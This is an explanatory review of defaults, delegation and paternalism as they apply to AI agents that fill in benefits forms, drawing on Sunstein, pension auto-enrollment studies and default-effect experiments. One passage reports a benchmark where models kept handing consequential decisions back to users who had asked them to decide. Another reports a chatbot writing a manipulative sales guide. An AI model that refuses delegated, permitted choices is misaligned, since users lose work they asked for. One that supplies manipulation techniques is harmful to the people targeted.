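People may not want to choose because they are busy, know little about the subject, fear making a mistake, find the decision painful, or want to avoid responsibility and later regret. Sunstein points out that the usual arguments for freedom of choice also support letting them delegate. If individuals know best what is good for them, as Mill argued, then someone who would rather leave her retirement plan to a specialist presumably knows best about that too. If freedom of choice matters because it respects people's autonomy, then delegating a decision is one way to exercise that freedom, and refusing the delegation may be an insult.

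Whether requiring a choice is paternalistic depends on the reason for requiring it. A state that requires drivers to decide about organ donation in order to save other people's lives isn't being paternalistic. An employer is being paternalistic if it makes new employees choose a retirement plan because it thinks deciding will be good for them, when they would rather have a default. An agent that asks for a beneficiary's date of birth because it can't find it isn't being paternalistic. But if the user has said "just pick a sensible contribution rate" and the agent asks anyway for her own good, so that she learns about retirement saving, it is being paternalistic, like a student in one of Hausman's examples who refuses to help a classmate with a math problem because she thinks the classmate should work it out for herself.

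*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a user asks an AI assistant to make an important life decision and says they will act on its answer. In early trials, models handed the decision back so consistently that the researchers added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The benchmark treats handing the decision back as support for the user, for two reasons. The first is that current models shouldn't be relied on for consequential decisions in a single brief exchange. Refusing on this ground resembles a professional turning down work she can't do properly. The second is that people who let a model decide may become less the source of their own actions. Refusing for this reason is paternalistic in Sunstein's sense, because it overrides the user's request in order to benefit her, though it may still be justified.

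Sunstein often favors a compromise called simplified active choosing, as when a phone company asks customers whether they want to pick their own settings or have the ones that work best for most people. He concedes that even people who don't want to choose must then decide whether to. An agent can reduce this burden by asking once and remembering the answer. The user might tell it to settle routine details itself but to ask about money and family.

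There are two main objections to always respecting a choice not to choose. The first is that the choice may be a mistake. A person may be overreacting to one decision that went badly, or giving too much weight to the effort of learning and too little to its later benefits. Sunstein replies that opponents of paternalism usually respond to such mistakes by providing better information rather than overriding the choice. He also cites evidence that people tend to underestimate how much time choosing will take and overestimate its benefits, so they may choose too often. The second objection is that some choices are too central to a person's life to give away. Sunstein's examples include selling oneself into slavery, handing over one's vote and letting others decide one's religion or spouse. None of the four fields involves a choice that central, although deciding who inherits comes closest.

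### What people said about predictive shopping

A person can have the right to delegate a choice without wanting to. Sunstein examined this with predictive shopping, in which a seller uses data about a customer's past choices to buy things for her before she orders them. He imagines a bookseller who knows that a customer would buy any new book by Stephen King, Amartya Sen or Joyce Carol Oates, and a store that replaces another customer's toothpaste whenever he runs out. He suggests that the strongest reason to require an order is that no algorithm can yet predict purchases reliably. If that were the only reason, automatic purchases would become acceptable once the predictions were reliable enough.

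The working-paper version of *Choosing Not to Choose* reports a survey in which most respondents rejected predictive shopping and preferred to choose for themselves. The survey dates from 2014, when few people had experience of such a service, and it asked about purchases, where the seller may profit from a wrong guess. Respondents might feel differently about an agent that works for them and fills in forms. Still, the result suggests that many people distinguish between a company knowing what they would buy and having their permission to buy it.

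### Choice engines and "Liberal AI"

In his more recent work, Sunstein is optimistic that AI could help people who choose badly. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", which are tools, usually online, that recommend one or more options based on some information about a person and her preferences. Someone shopping for a laptop might say that it must cost less than $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for at least eight hours on a battery. *Brave New World?*, published in final form in 2025, develops the idea.

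Choice engines are mainly meant to help people who lack information or make predictable mistakes, such as giving too little weight to the future (present bias). In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. He acknowledges other research finding that buyers pay close attention to fuel economy. A choice engine could show a buyer the long-run savings, rank cars as good, better and best for her, and still let her buy any of them.

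Choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees. If one concluded that a new employee should save 8 percent, it might recommend that rate or set it as the default. A moderately paternalistic engine would make other rates harder to choose, for example by requiring extra clicks or asking whether she was sure. A highly paternalistic one would refuse any other rate. Sunstein considers it reasonable to enroll employees automatically in whichever retirement plan is most likely to improve their well-being, given what the employer knows about them, with the option to switch.

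He also warns that an engine might rely on a few crude facts such as age and income, have biases of its own, or serve a designer who wants people's money. In 2024, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars. It listed ten techniques, including false urgency and quoting monthly payments instead of the full price, and added ethical warnings at the beginning and end. He thinks the law should restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

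In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that AI engines that advise people can be compatible with liberalism. They can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting for missing information and bias, and personalization helps because people want different things. Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that individuals know more about their own lives than outsiders do. An engine with access to someone's medical records and bank statements may weaken that argument in some areas, but the person can still reject its advice.

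Brendan McCord replies, in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, that a choice engine is most dangerous when it works well.

1. People govern themselves only if they use their own judgment to set the standards by which they evaluate their options.
2. An engine that steers someone toward what she would choose if she were informed and unbiased has to decide what counts as a bias, and so sets part of the standard itself.
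3. The more often it is right, the more sense it makes to defer to it, and the less she exercises her own judgment.
4. A good choice engine can therefore weaken self-government while leaving every option open and improving every choice.

The third premise is an empirical prediction, and Sunstein replies that people who delegate dull decisions may use the time to think harder about the ones they care about. The argument is also much stronger against an engine that someone consults about everything than against an agent that fills in one form.

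Hausman's work supports the second premise, which doesn't depend on whether people lose skills. He thinks it hopeless to base policy on people's "true" preferences, because officials could never discover them even if they exist. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that looking for a person's "purified" preferences conflicts with the finding that people don't have a stable ranking of options. He thinks paternalists actually rely on rough generalizations, such as "health usually matters more than sweets." These can be wrong for an individual. For example, a man who has just lost his job may be better off today with chocolate cake than with fruit.

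An agent might know that a user has lost their job, which a government would not, so it can avoid some of the errors a government would make in setting defaults. More information doesn't help if the user has no settled preference to discover. Sunstein's law students valued the same vacation differently depending on the default they started with, and an agent that knew everything about a student would still have to decide which valuation to use.

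### Five questions about an agent's default

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any default that an agent sets.

1. Would the user endorse it if she knew about it? This comes from Bovens's requirement that people act on reasons they can accept, and from Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off by their own lights.
2. Did the agent disclose it? Bovens, Yeung, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum all worry about influence that people can't see.
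3. Can she leave it easily? Sunstein's defense of choice engines depends heavily on this.
4. Does she keep it for reasons or through inattention? Hausman and Welch object to influence that relies on inattention.
5. Did she delegate this kind of choice? *Choosing Not to Choose* makes delegation an exercise of autonomy.

Suppose the employee told the agent to fill in the forms and use its judgment. The agent entered a 5 percent contribution, named the man she lives with as beneficiary, chose email statements and agreed to data sharing. It submitted the forms and sent her a short note listing the four choices and explaining how to change them.

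| | 5 percent contribution | Partner as beneficiary | Email statements | Data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would she endorse it? | Perhaps; she may have no settled view | Probably now, perhaps not in ten years | Probably | Probably, if the agent predicts well |
| Did the agent disclose it? | Yes, but not its reasons | Yes | Yes | Partly; the note doesn't explain what data the company gets |
| Can she leave it easily? | Yes, for future pay | Yes, while she is alive and remembers | Yes | Only in part |
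| Reasons or inattention? | Mostly inattention | Reasons at first, inattention later | Inattention | Inattention |
| Did she delegate it? | Arguably | Doubtful | Yes | No |

The email setting does well on every question but the fourth. The user will probably keep it because she doesn't care enough to think about it, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that. Relying on inattention is a more serious concern when the stakes are high or someone else benefits from it.

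For data sharing, the first and last questions conflict. A general instruction to fill in forms doesn't clearly authorize the agent to consent on her behalf, however sure it is that she would agree. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes a user who delegates to an agent as transferring her authority and exercising her autonomy, but only within the scope she has authorized. The law of agency sets similar limits on human representatives. Without clearer instructions, the agent should ask her or make sure the box is unticked.

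Studies of users also support treating authorization separately from accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. They regretted delegating because of unauthorized actions, not incorrect output. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people separately judged how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Some also valued taking part in an activity for its own sake. A user who tells an agent to "use your judgment" in preparing a will may therefore want it to handle the paperwork but not decide who inherits.

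The contribution rate raises the opposite problem. If she had asked the agent to pick a sensible rate, she would clearly have delegated the choice, but the first question might still have no definite answer. She might endorse whichever rate the agent entered, whether 5 or 8 percent. Her approval would then be weak evidence of which rate is better for her, so the agent should explain its figure and make it easy to change. An explanation such as "I chose 5 percent because you have high-interest debt" gives her a reason she can dispute.

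Naming her partner as beneficiary is probably better than leaving the field blank today, but the designation could become outdated if they separate. The agent could suggest her partner and wait for her approval, which would settle the question of permission now. A reminder to review the choice after a separation, marriage or birth would reduce the later risk.

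## Field evidence from automatic enrollment in pensions

The good or harm a default does depends on how many people keep it and what they do in the following years. Pensions provide the best field evidence on both, because economists can use payroll records to follow employees for years after an employer picks a contribution rate for them.

### A new default at one company

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) default on April 1, 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, choose a contribution rate of up to 15 percent of pay, and divide the money among nine funds. After the change, the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined, at a contribution rate of 3 percent, with the money invested entirely in a low-risk money market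 fund. The available rates and funds stayed the same, as did the company's match, which after a year's service was 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay.

Among employees with 3 to 15 months on the job, 37 percent of those hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86 percent of those hired in the year after. (Thaler and Sunstein's starting figure of 49 percent is for the earlier group a year later, when more of them had signed up.) The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility alone made almost no difference. Automatic enrollment also narrowed the gaps between pay groups. Their participation rates had ranged from 13 to 68 percent, and afterward they ranged from 80 to 95 percent.

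Most people kept the default settings. Of the employees hired under automatic enrollment, 61 percent were still contributing exactly 3 percent, with all of it in the money market fund. Only 1 percent of earlier employees had picked that combination. The share of participants at the default fell gradually, from 92 percent after one month on the job to 57 percent after 15 months.

Some of the people at 3 percent would otherwise have saved more. By comparing the two groups, Madrian and Shea estimated that about 49 percent of employees were in the plan only because of automatic enrollment, and another 4 percent would have picked a 3 percent rate anyway. Since 65 percent of employees were at 3 percent, that leaves 12 percent who would probably have chosen a different rate. It would usually have been a higher one, since three-quarters of participants who signed up for themselves contributed at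 least 6 percent. After her first year, an employee who stays at 3 percent saves 4.5 percent of her pay including the match, while one who contributes 6 percent saves 9 percent.

The default raised some people's contributions and lowered other people's, so it affected average contributions much less than participation. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews field studies and reports that automatic enrollment at this company raised average contributions by 1.1 percent of pay in the first 3 to 15 months and by only 0.5 percent at 26 months.

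### Why the effect shrinks

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues examined this fading at nine US firms that changed their defaults between 2005 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrollment. Two already had automatic enrollment and added auto-escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate by 1 percent of pay each year, up to a cap, unless she opts out. Three introduced both at once. The new defaults applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

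The study converts each employee's record into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance by the time she left the firm. The calculation assumes a 5 percent annual return, includes the employer contributions she was entitled to keep, and subtracts whatever she took out in cash. Suppose an employee contributes 3 percent of her pay for two years and her employer adds 1.5 percent, so she appears to be saving 4.5 percent. If she leaves before she is entitled to keep the employer's money, the rate falls to 3 percent. If she also cashes out 42 percent of her balance, the average at these firms, it falls to about 1.7 percent.

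A simple projection from employees' first year put the average effect across the nine firms at 2.6 percentage points of pay, assuming that 85 percent of employees would accept escalation and that nobody would lose employer contributions or withdraw money. The full calculation put it at 0.6 points. Automatic enrollment alone raised saving by 0.6 points, adding auto-escalation raised it by 0.2, and introducing both raised it by 0.8.

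*Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this work and breaks down the decline at the four firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone.

| What the estimate takes into account | Increase in saving, in percentage points of pay |
|---|---|
| First year of contributions, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Five years of contributions | 1.8 |
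| Also employer contributions that departing employees lose | 1.5 |
| Also cash withdrawals | 0.6 |

The fall from 2.2 to 1.8 happens because employees who have to sign up eventually do, and then raise their rates faster than those the firm enrolled. Employees are less passive than their first-year data suggest. At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, about half of the people still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. At one firm with a 5 percent default, the gap in total contributions shrank from 2.3 percent of pay to 0.6 within a year, even though automatically enrolled employees were still more likely to participate. Choi and colleagues infer that the default kept some people below the rate they would have picked.

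*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 100 US plans. The gains from automatic enrollment were large at 12 months but modest on average by 36 months, although it still made savings less unequal. In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, the lasting gains went to people who saved little. After three years at 34 firms with a 3 percent default, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed as much as the median employee enrolled automatically, but at the 25th percentile, employees enrolled automatically had still contributed more.

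Accounting for catch-up also lowers the estimated cost of opting out, which was about $2,000 in earlier models. Someone who contributes nothing in her first year and 6 percent in her second gets about the same total match as someone who contributes 3 percent in both. Once Choukhmane included this, he could explain the delay with a cost of about $250.

People may also offset the effect of a default in their next job. In UK data, workers whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join a new employer's pension if they had to sign up for it. Choukhmane's main explanation is that they had already saved more and so needed to save less. Some may instead have been waiting to be enrolled automatically. In Choukhmane's online appendix, the drop was larger where the new employer was due to start automatic enrollment within a year. Among the other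 workers, the drop was 7.5 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

**Opting out of escalation.** The 85 percent acceptance rate came from an earlier study that mostly counted how many employees had opted out before their first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose. Across 21 plans with default escalation, only 43 percent of employees escalated on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. Many who accepted an increase would have made one anyway, since employees without default escalation raised their rates almost as fast. Reported acceptance is about 60 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. With Vanguard's rates, the estimated effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9 points, but this generously assumes that none of the additional people would have increased their contributions on their own.

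**Job changes.** Between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left these firms within five years. Employer contributions often belong to the employee only after she has stayed for a set time, a rule called vesting. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost all of the employer's matching contributions. Someone who moves between two firms with auto-escalation also starts again at the lowest contribution rate.

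**Cash withdrawals** were the largest loss at the four firms in the table. Employees cashed out 42 percent of their balances when they left. During the study period, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and mail the employee a check without her consent, and almost none of that money stayed in the retirement system. Automatically enrolled employees were more likely to leave with small balances, so the share they cashed out was about 9 percentage points higher than other employees'.

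Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimates assume that people repeat the same behavior in every later job. The effect is also not trivial, since at the four firms with automatic enrollment alone it equaled about a fifth of what the comparison group saved. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell interprets the results to mean that automatic policies still help and do little harm, but help much less than the same researchers once thought.

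Evidence from state programs is more favorable. Several US states require employers without a retirement plan to enroll workers automatically in individual accounts, known as auto-IRAs. Willingham (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment and Optimal Defaults in a Second-Best Setting*, found persistent increases in savings, which participants kept after leaving the job. *Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (2025) puts the increase at 1.35 percentage points of pay, or 240 percent, which implies that these workers had been saving about 0.6 percent of pay. Defaults change more when people would otherwise have done little, and these workers, with no plan at work to join later, probably had less opportunity to catch up by themselves.

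### Defaults that people reject

Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a UK firm whose default contribution rate, 12 percent of pay, suited almost nobody. The firm did not match the first 12 percent of pay that an employee contributed, but it matched the next 6 percent in full. An employee who contributed 12 percent for two years therefore received no match. Contributing 6 percent one year and 18 percent the next would have added up to the same total and earned her a match worth 6 percent of a year's pay.

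Most employees noticed that the default contribution rate was wrong for them. After a year only 25 percent were still at that rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. But 66 percent had kept the default investments, including many who had changed their rate. They may have known roughly how much they could afford to save but not how to invest it, or the investments may have suited them. The first explanation fits what Carroll and colleagues suggest, which is to ask employees how much they want to save but give them a default fund.

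The people who stayed at 12 percent earned about a third less than their contribution rate would predict. It seems unlikely that they stayed because 12 percent was close to what they wanted, since among employees who did opt out, the lower-paid chose rates further from 12 percent than the higher-paid did. The researchers conclude that lower-paid employees faced greater obstacles to making a decision, such as procrastination or unfamiliarity with finance. The study covers a single firm and has no comparison group, but it is a reason not to judge a bad default by the majority who opt out.

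A default can also suit some people but not others. Choukhmane studied 101 US plans that raised an existing default. When the default rose by 3 points, average contributions rose by about 1.5 percent of pay. But participation fell by a little under 2 percentage points, and about 3 percent more employees contributed something, but less than the old default. An employee who wants to save 1 percent of pay might not bother to change a 3 percent default, but would lower a 6 percent default to 1 percent. Willingham found that auto-IRA participants with higher default rates were more likely to stop saving altogether.

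Even a default that most people reject can have a large effect. *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, by Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, found that when Germany began automatically enrolling low earners in its public pension system, participation rose by 23 percentage points even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

### Keeping a default, changing the result and being better off

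The pension studies separately measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether people keep a default, whether it achieves its aim, and whether it is a good default.

| | Question | Pension evidence | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Do people keep the default? | 61 percent stayed at the default rate and fund | How often users leave the agent's choice in place |
| Outcome | Do they end up with something different? | Saving rose by 0.6 points in the long run | What users end up with, compared with what they would have had if the agent had asked |
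| Welfare | Are they better off? | Depends on what they gave up, and on whose values count | Whether the result serves users' own aims |

Suppose a company automatically enrolls three employees at a 3 percent contribution rate. The first would have chosen 3 percent anyway, so the default changes only her paperwork. The second would have chosen 6 percent, but she stays at 3 and loses part of the employer match. The third would have put off joining for two years. She starts at 3 percent and soon moves to 6, so she is counted as having left the default, although it may have helped her more than it helped either of the others.

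A larger pension doesn't necessarily make employees wealthier, because they may borrow or use other savings to fund it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues describe a study of small UK employers, to which the government had randomly assigned start dates for automatic enrollment. Each month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the gain. But employees also defaulted on fewer loans, and their credit scores rose slightly. Choukhmane, in *Research*, summarizes later work with Christopher Palmer on the UK's increase in minimum contributions from 2 to 8 percent of salary. On average, people paid for only a third of the increase by spending less, and the rest came from borrowing and their other savings.

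Greater wealth in retirement doesn't prove that automatic enrollment makes people better off either. The withdrawals that account for much of the decline in *Smaller than We Thought?* may have paid rent between jobs, and Choi and colleagues say they don't attempt a welfare analysis. Choukhmane's 2019 draft does attempt one, and the result depends on the policymaker's values. If the policymaker values the future as much as employees do and gives low earners no special weight, having employees sign up themselves is better than enrolling them automatically. If the policymaker is more patient than employees, or cares more about low earners, the best policy is a default near the highest rate the employer matches. Employees behave the same way in both cases, so more data on their behavior couldn't show which policy is better.

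To learn about outcomes as well as uptake, an agent's developer would have to compare users who got a default with similar users who were asked, and follow both groups long enough to see what they changed later. To judge whether users were better off, the developer would also need evidence about what they were trying to achieve.

### What carries over to agents

Inertia very probably carries over to defaults set by AI agents. If an agent enters a contribution rate of 5 percent for a new employee, she has to notice the figure, decide on a better one and change it, much as she would if her employer had set it. The harm to people whom a default doesn't fit probably carries over too, and it may again fall mostly on users with less money or less knowledge of the subject.

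Pension contributions recur every payday, so an employee who starts at the wrong rate can make up for it later. This may not carry over to AI agents, whose defaults can also govern one-time actions. A user can't make up later for a nonrefundable ticket or an email the agent has already sent, so the default's initial effect may be permanent.

An employee also faces a pension default about once per job, whereas a user might face dozens of an agent's defaults in a day. With repetition, the user could get better at spotting the ones that matter, or she could stop checking them. Pension records can't show which, because employees face the decision so rarely.

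Few of these studies involve defaults tailored to the person, as an agent's can be. In *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, Goda and Manchester studied a firm that assigned existing employees to different default plans according to age. The default raised enrollment in the assigned plan by 60 percentage points, so defaults can strongly affect choices even when they vary between people. Goda and Manchester calculate that varying defaults could considerably increase welfare.

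Tailoring can also introduce errors that a uniform default avoids. Choukhmane's research page describes a 2026 study in which a representative sample of people wrote prompts asking for financial advice, and researchers gave those prompts to GPT-5.2. Following the advice would generally have moved people closer to what economic theory recommends, with larger savings buffers and more diversified investments. But the model recommended different shares of stocks to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference came from differences in the prompts men and women wrote, and one-third from gender labels attached to otherwise identical prompts.

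An employer's default may also work as advice. Madrian and Shea looked at longer-serving employees, whom the company never enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan after the company adopted the new default were much more likely to put all their money in the money market fund than those who had joined before. They had to pick a fund themselves, so inertia can't explain their choice, and they seem to have taken the company's default as a recommendation. A user might give an agent's choice more weight than these employees gave the company's, because the agent has seen her bank statements, or less, because she knows it is guessing.

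An agent could also help when an employee changes jobs, a problem that a single employer can't easily solve. Choi and colleagues identify this move as a key weakness of the US system and suggest carrying the employee's contribution rate over to her next employer automatically. An agent that stays with her could propose her old rate when it fills in the new forms, and ask whether she wants to move a small balance into another retirement account before her former employer mails her a check.

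## Experiments on why people keep defaults and follow AI suggestions

Payroll records show that many employees keep the contribution rate their employer picked, but not why. An employee may stay at 3 percent because changing it takes effort, because she takes the figure as her employer's advice, or because she now judges every other rate against it. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, set out these three explanations and think it unlikely that any one covers every case.

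The right remedy depends on why the user keeps the default. If she stays at the 5 percent savings rate her agent entered because changing it takes effort, making it easier to change should help. If she takes the 5 percent as advice, the agent can tell her that it was guessing. If the figure has already shaped how she thinks about saving, neither step may do much, and the agent should have asked her before she saw a number.

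### The effort of acting and of thinking

Leaving a default can take practical effort, such as finding the form, and mental effort, such as working out how much to save. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested possible reasons people keep defaults at one of the largest private firms in Afghanistan, which was introducing a salary-linked savings account. In the working-paper version, they randomly assigned 949 employees to different versions of the account, some with a default contribution of 5 percent and others with zero. Employees with the 5 percent default were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. To get the same increase with money alone, the firm would have had to add 50 cents to every dollar employees saved.

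The researchers then used further interventions to separate the explanations. They concluded that most of the effect came from employees giving too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do in the model by Carroll and colleagues, and finding it hard to think through different savings scenarios. A one-click button for changing the rate doesn't make those scenarios easier to think through. An agent might help more by calculating how much monthly pay the user would have left at 3, 5 and 8 percent.

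People seem to rely on defaults more when they have little time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) examined decision time in four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Making the desired behavior the default had a clear advantage when decision times were short, but little or none when they were longer. This matters for agents because people often delegate tasks when they are in a hurry.

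Accepting a default without much thought can also be sensible. Caplin and Martin point out in *Defaults and Attention* that if the default is usually good, a person has less reason to look at the other options. They used decision time as a proxy for attention and found that good defaults led people to "drop out" of the decision and accept the default without examining it.

### The default read as advice

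McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, studied the second cause by separating the people who set a default from the people who see it. In their organ-donation scenarios, participants who played the policymaker tended to pick the default that matched their own view of donation. Other participants learned only which default a policymaker had picked, and they inferred from it what the policymaker thought people ought to do. This inference was reasonable, since the defaults did tend to reflect the policymakers' views, and participants made it even though they had no form to fill in.

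Better evidence that people's inferences about a policymaker affect their decisions comes from Madrian and Shea's study, in which longer-serving employees took up the newcomers' default fund. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) also cites research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

Users may treat an agent's default as stronger advice than the agent intended. An employer that enrolls its whole workforce at 3 percent has presumably given the figure some thought. An agent may have entered 5 percent after studying the user's debts, or only because the form required a number.

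### The default as a starting point

To study the third cause, Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had remodeled their home and installed 18 light bulbs. Some read that the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total. Others read that they were efficient compact fluorescent bulbs and cost $54. The contractor offered to have someone swap the bulbs with no charge for labor, so switching took almost no effort. In the first experiment, 44 percent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20 percent when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

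Participants also listed their thoughts about the choice. They tended to list points in favor of the installed bulbs earlier, and they listed more of them. These thoughts predicted which bulb they chose, but their answers about how easy the choice was and what the contractor seemed to want did not. Dinner and colleagues' explanation is that people consider the case for one option first, and recalling those reasons makes reasons for the other option harder to retrieve.

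Another experiment, with 126 participants, changed the order of those thoughts. When participants had to list points for the installed bulbs first, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they had to list points for the alternative first, the difference was 7 points, which could have been due to chance. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The default may also have influenced people as much as before, while the listing exercise pushed them about equally hard in the other direction.

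An agent could borrow the method by giving the best reason for a different contribution rate before the reason for the one it chose. For example, it might first explain that 6 percent would earn the full employer match, then explain why it entered 5 percent. The experiment used imaginary light bulbs, so it is only weak evidence that this would work.

### How large default effects are

In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues also pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Every study compared an opt-in version of a decision with an opt-out version. On average, people's choices moved toward the preset option by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no outcome.

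Individual results varied widely. In 46 of the 58, people were significantly more likely to choose an option when it was the default. In two they were significantly less likely, and the other 10 showed no significant effect. By the standard measure, about 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental decisions, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

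Two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to involve each of the three causes. Default effects were larger in studies where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. How easy it was to keep the default made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against effort as a cause, because the experiments rarely varied effort much, while real policies do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement.

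The 27-point average is the difference between two opposite defaults, so it doesn't measure the effect of an agent setting a default instead of asking. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ-donation experiment that included a group who had to choose without a default.

| Arrangement | Share who chose to donate |
|---|---|
| Donating is the default | 82 percent |
| No default; people must choose | 79 percent |
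| Not donating is the default | 42 percent |

The two defaults produced results 40 points apart. The donor default was only 3 points from active choosing, while the other default was 37 points away. An agent's default may change the overall result very little if it matches what most users would have chosen anyway, but it can change the result a great deal if it doesn't.

### The dispute over publication bias

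Journals may be more willing to publish a study that finds a large effect than one that finds none. An average of published studies would then exaggerate the true effect. This problem, called publication bias, set off a dispute in 2022 about whether nudges work at all.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 publications on many kinds of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Defaults had the largest effect, about 0.62, close to the figure from Jachimowicz and colleagues. They also reported signs of moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that combines several models of how selective publication might have distorted the results. Their estimate of the average effect fell to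 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The reply's title refers to an average across many kinds of nudges, including reminders, labels and information about other people's behavior, as well as defaults. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that inform people or help them follow through on their intentions. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, the group that includes defaults, the evidence was inconclusive. That group also includes other changes, such as altering the range of options, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of defaults. Because effects varied so much, some nudges could work well even if the average were close to zero.

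Jachimowicz and colleagues had already looked for publication bias among default studies alone. One of their tests suggested that eight results were missing and that these would have been larger than average. Filling them in raised the estimated effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of an effect everyone expects. A second test found no significant bias, but the team warns that such tests can mislead when studies differ as much as these do.

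The field evidence, including the randomized experiment in Afghanistan, is a better reason to believe that defaults can have large effects. The average from the literature is much less useful for predicting what a particular default will do, so a developer who wants to know how often users will keep an agent's choices will have to measure it.

### Telling people about the default

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) found that defaults influenced people's choices even when people were told about them. The study tested Bovens's remark that nudges work better in the dark, which suggests that a default should lose much of its effect once people know about it. Participants completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what medical treatment a person would want if they became too ill to say. Some options were already selected. The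 researchers told some participants about these defaults beforehand, and told others afterward and let them revise their answers.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, used a default in a laboratory experiment on contributions to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. The default raised contributions, and none of the messages significantly changed its effect.

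Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosure could make a default seem fairer without protecting people from its influence. Having people spell out their preferences for the default or its alternative before they decided did reduce that influence. Similarly, in the light-bulb experiment, listing the case for the alternative first weakened the default's effect.

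A disclosed default passes Bovens's test, but these experiments suggest that people often keep a default even after recognizing it. This is discouraging for an agent that states its assumptions so that users will correct its errors. The disclosure experiments don't support a drop as large as the one assumed in the mailing-address example, where uncorrected errors fell from 80 percent to 20.

These experiments don't rule out that stating an assumption helps users reconsider it, because participants could already see the preselected option and the message only explained it. A stated assumption also tells the user that the agent made a choice. A user who doesn't know that the agent named a beneficiary can't reconsider the name. Stating a previously silent assumption could therefore have a larger effect than adding a warning to a visible default.

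### How far people followed an AI's portfolio

An AI's suggestion can serve as advice without being a default. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such advice influences people in a decision similar to those on the benefits forms. They recruited 400 South Korean employees, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions required them to choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their choices. Participants' bonuses depended on how their final portfolios performed in a simulation, so both expected return and risk could affect what they earned.

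Each participant saw one of two recommended portfolios, chosen at random. The aggressive one put 60 percent of the balance into high-risk products, and the conservative one put in 20 percent. In the final portfolios, the high-risk shares of the two groups differed by about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 in the recommendations. Across all 11 products, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to participants' choices.

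Most participants treated the recommendation as one opinion to combine with their own. After seeing it, 81 percent revised their portfolio. Of those, 95 percent moved toward the recommendation, on average by about half the distance. The experiment had no group that could revise without seeing advice, so some of the 81 percent may have just wanted another try. The 37 percent figure doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing people randomly assigned different advice.

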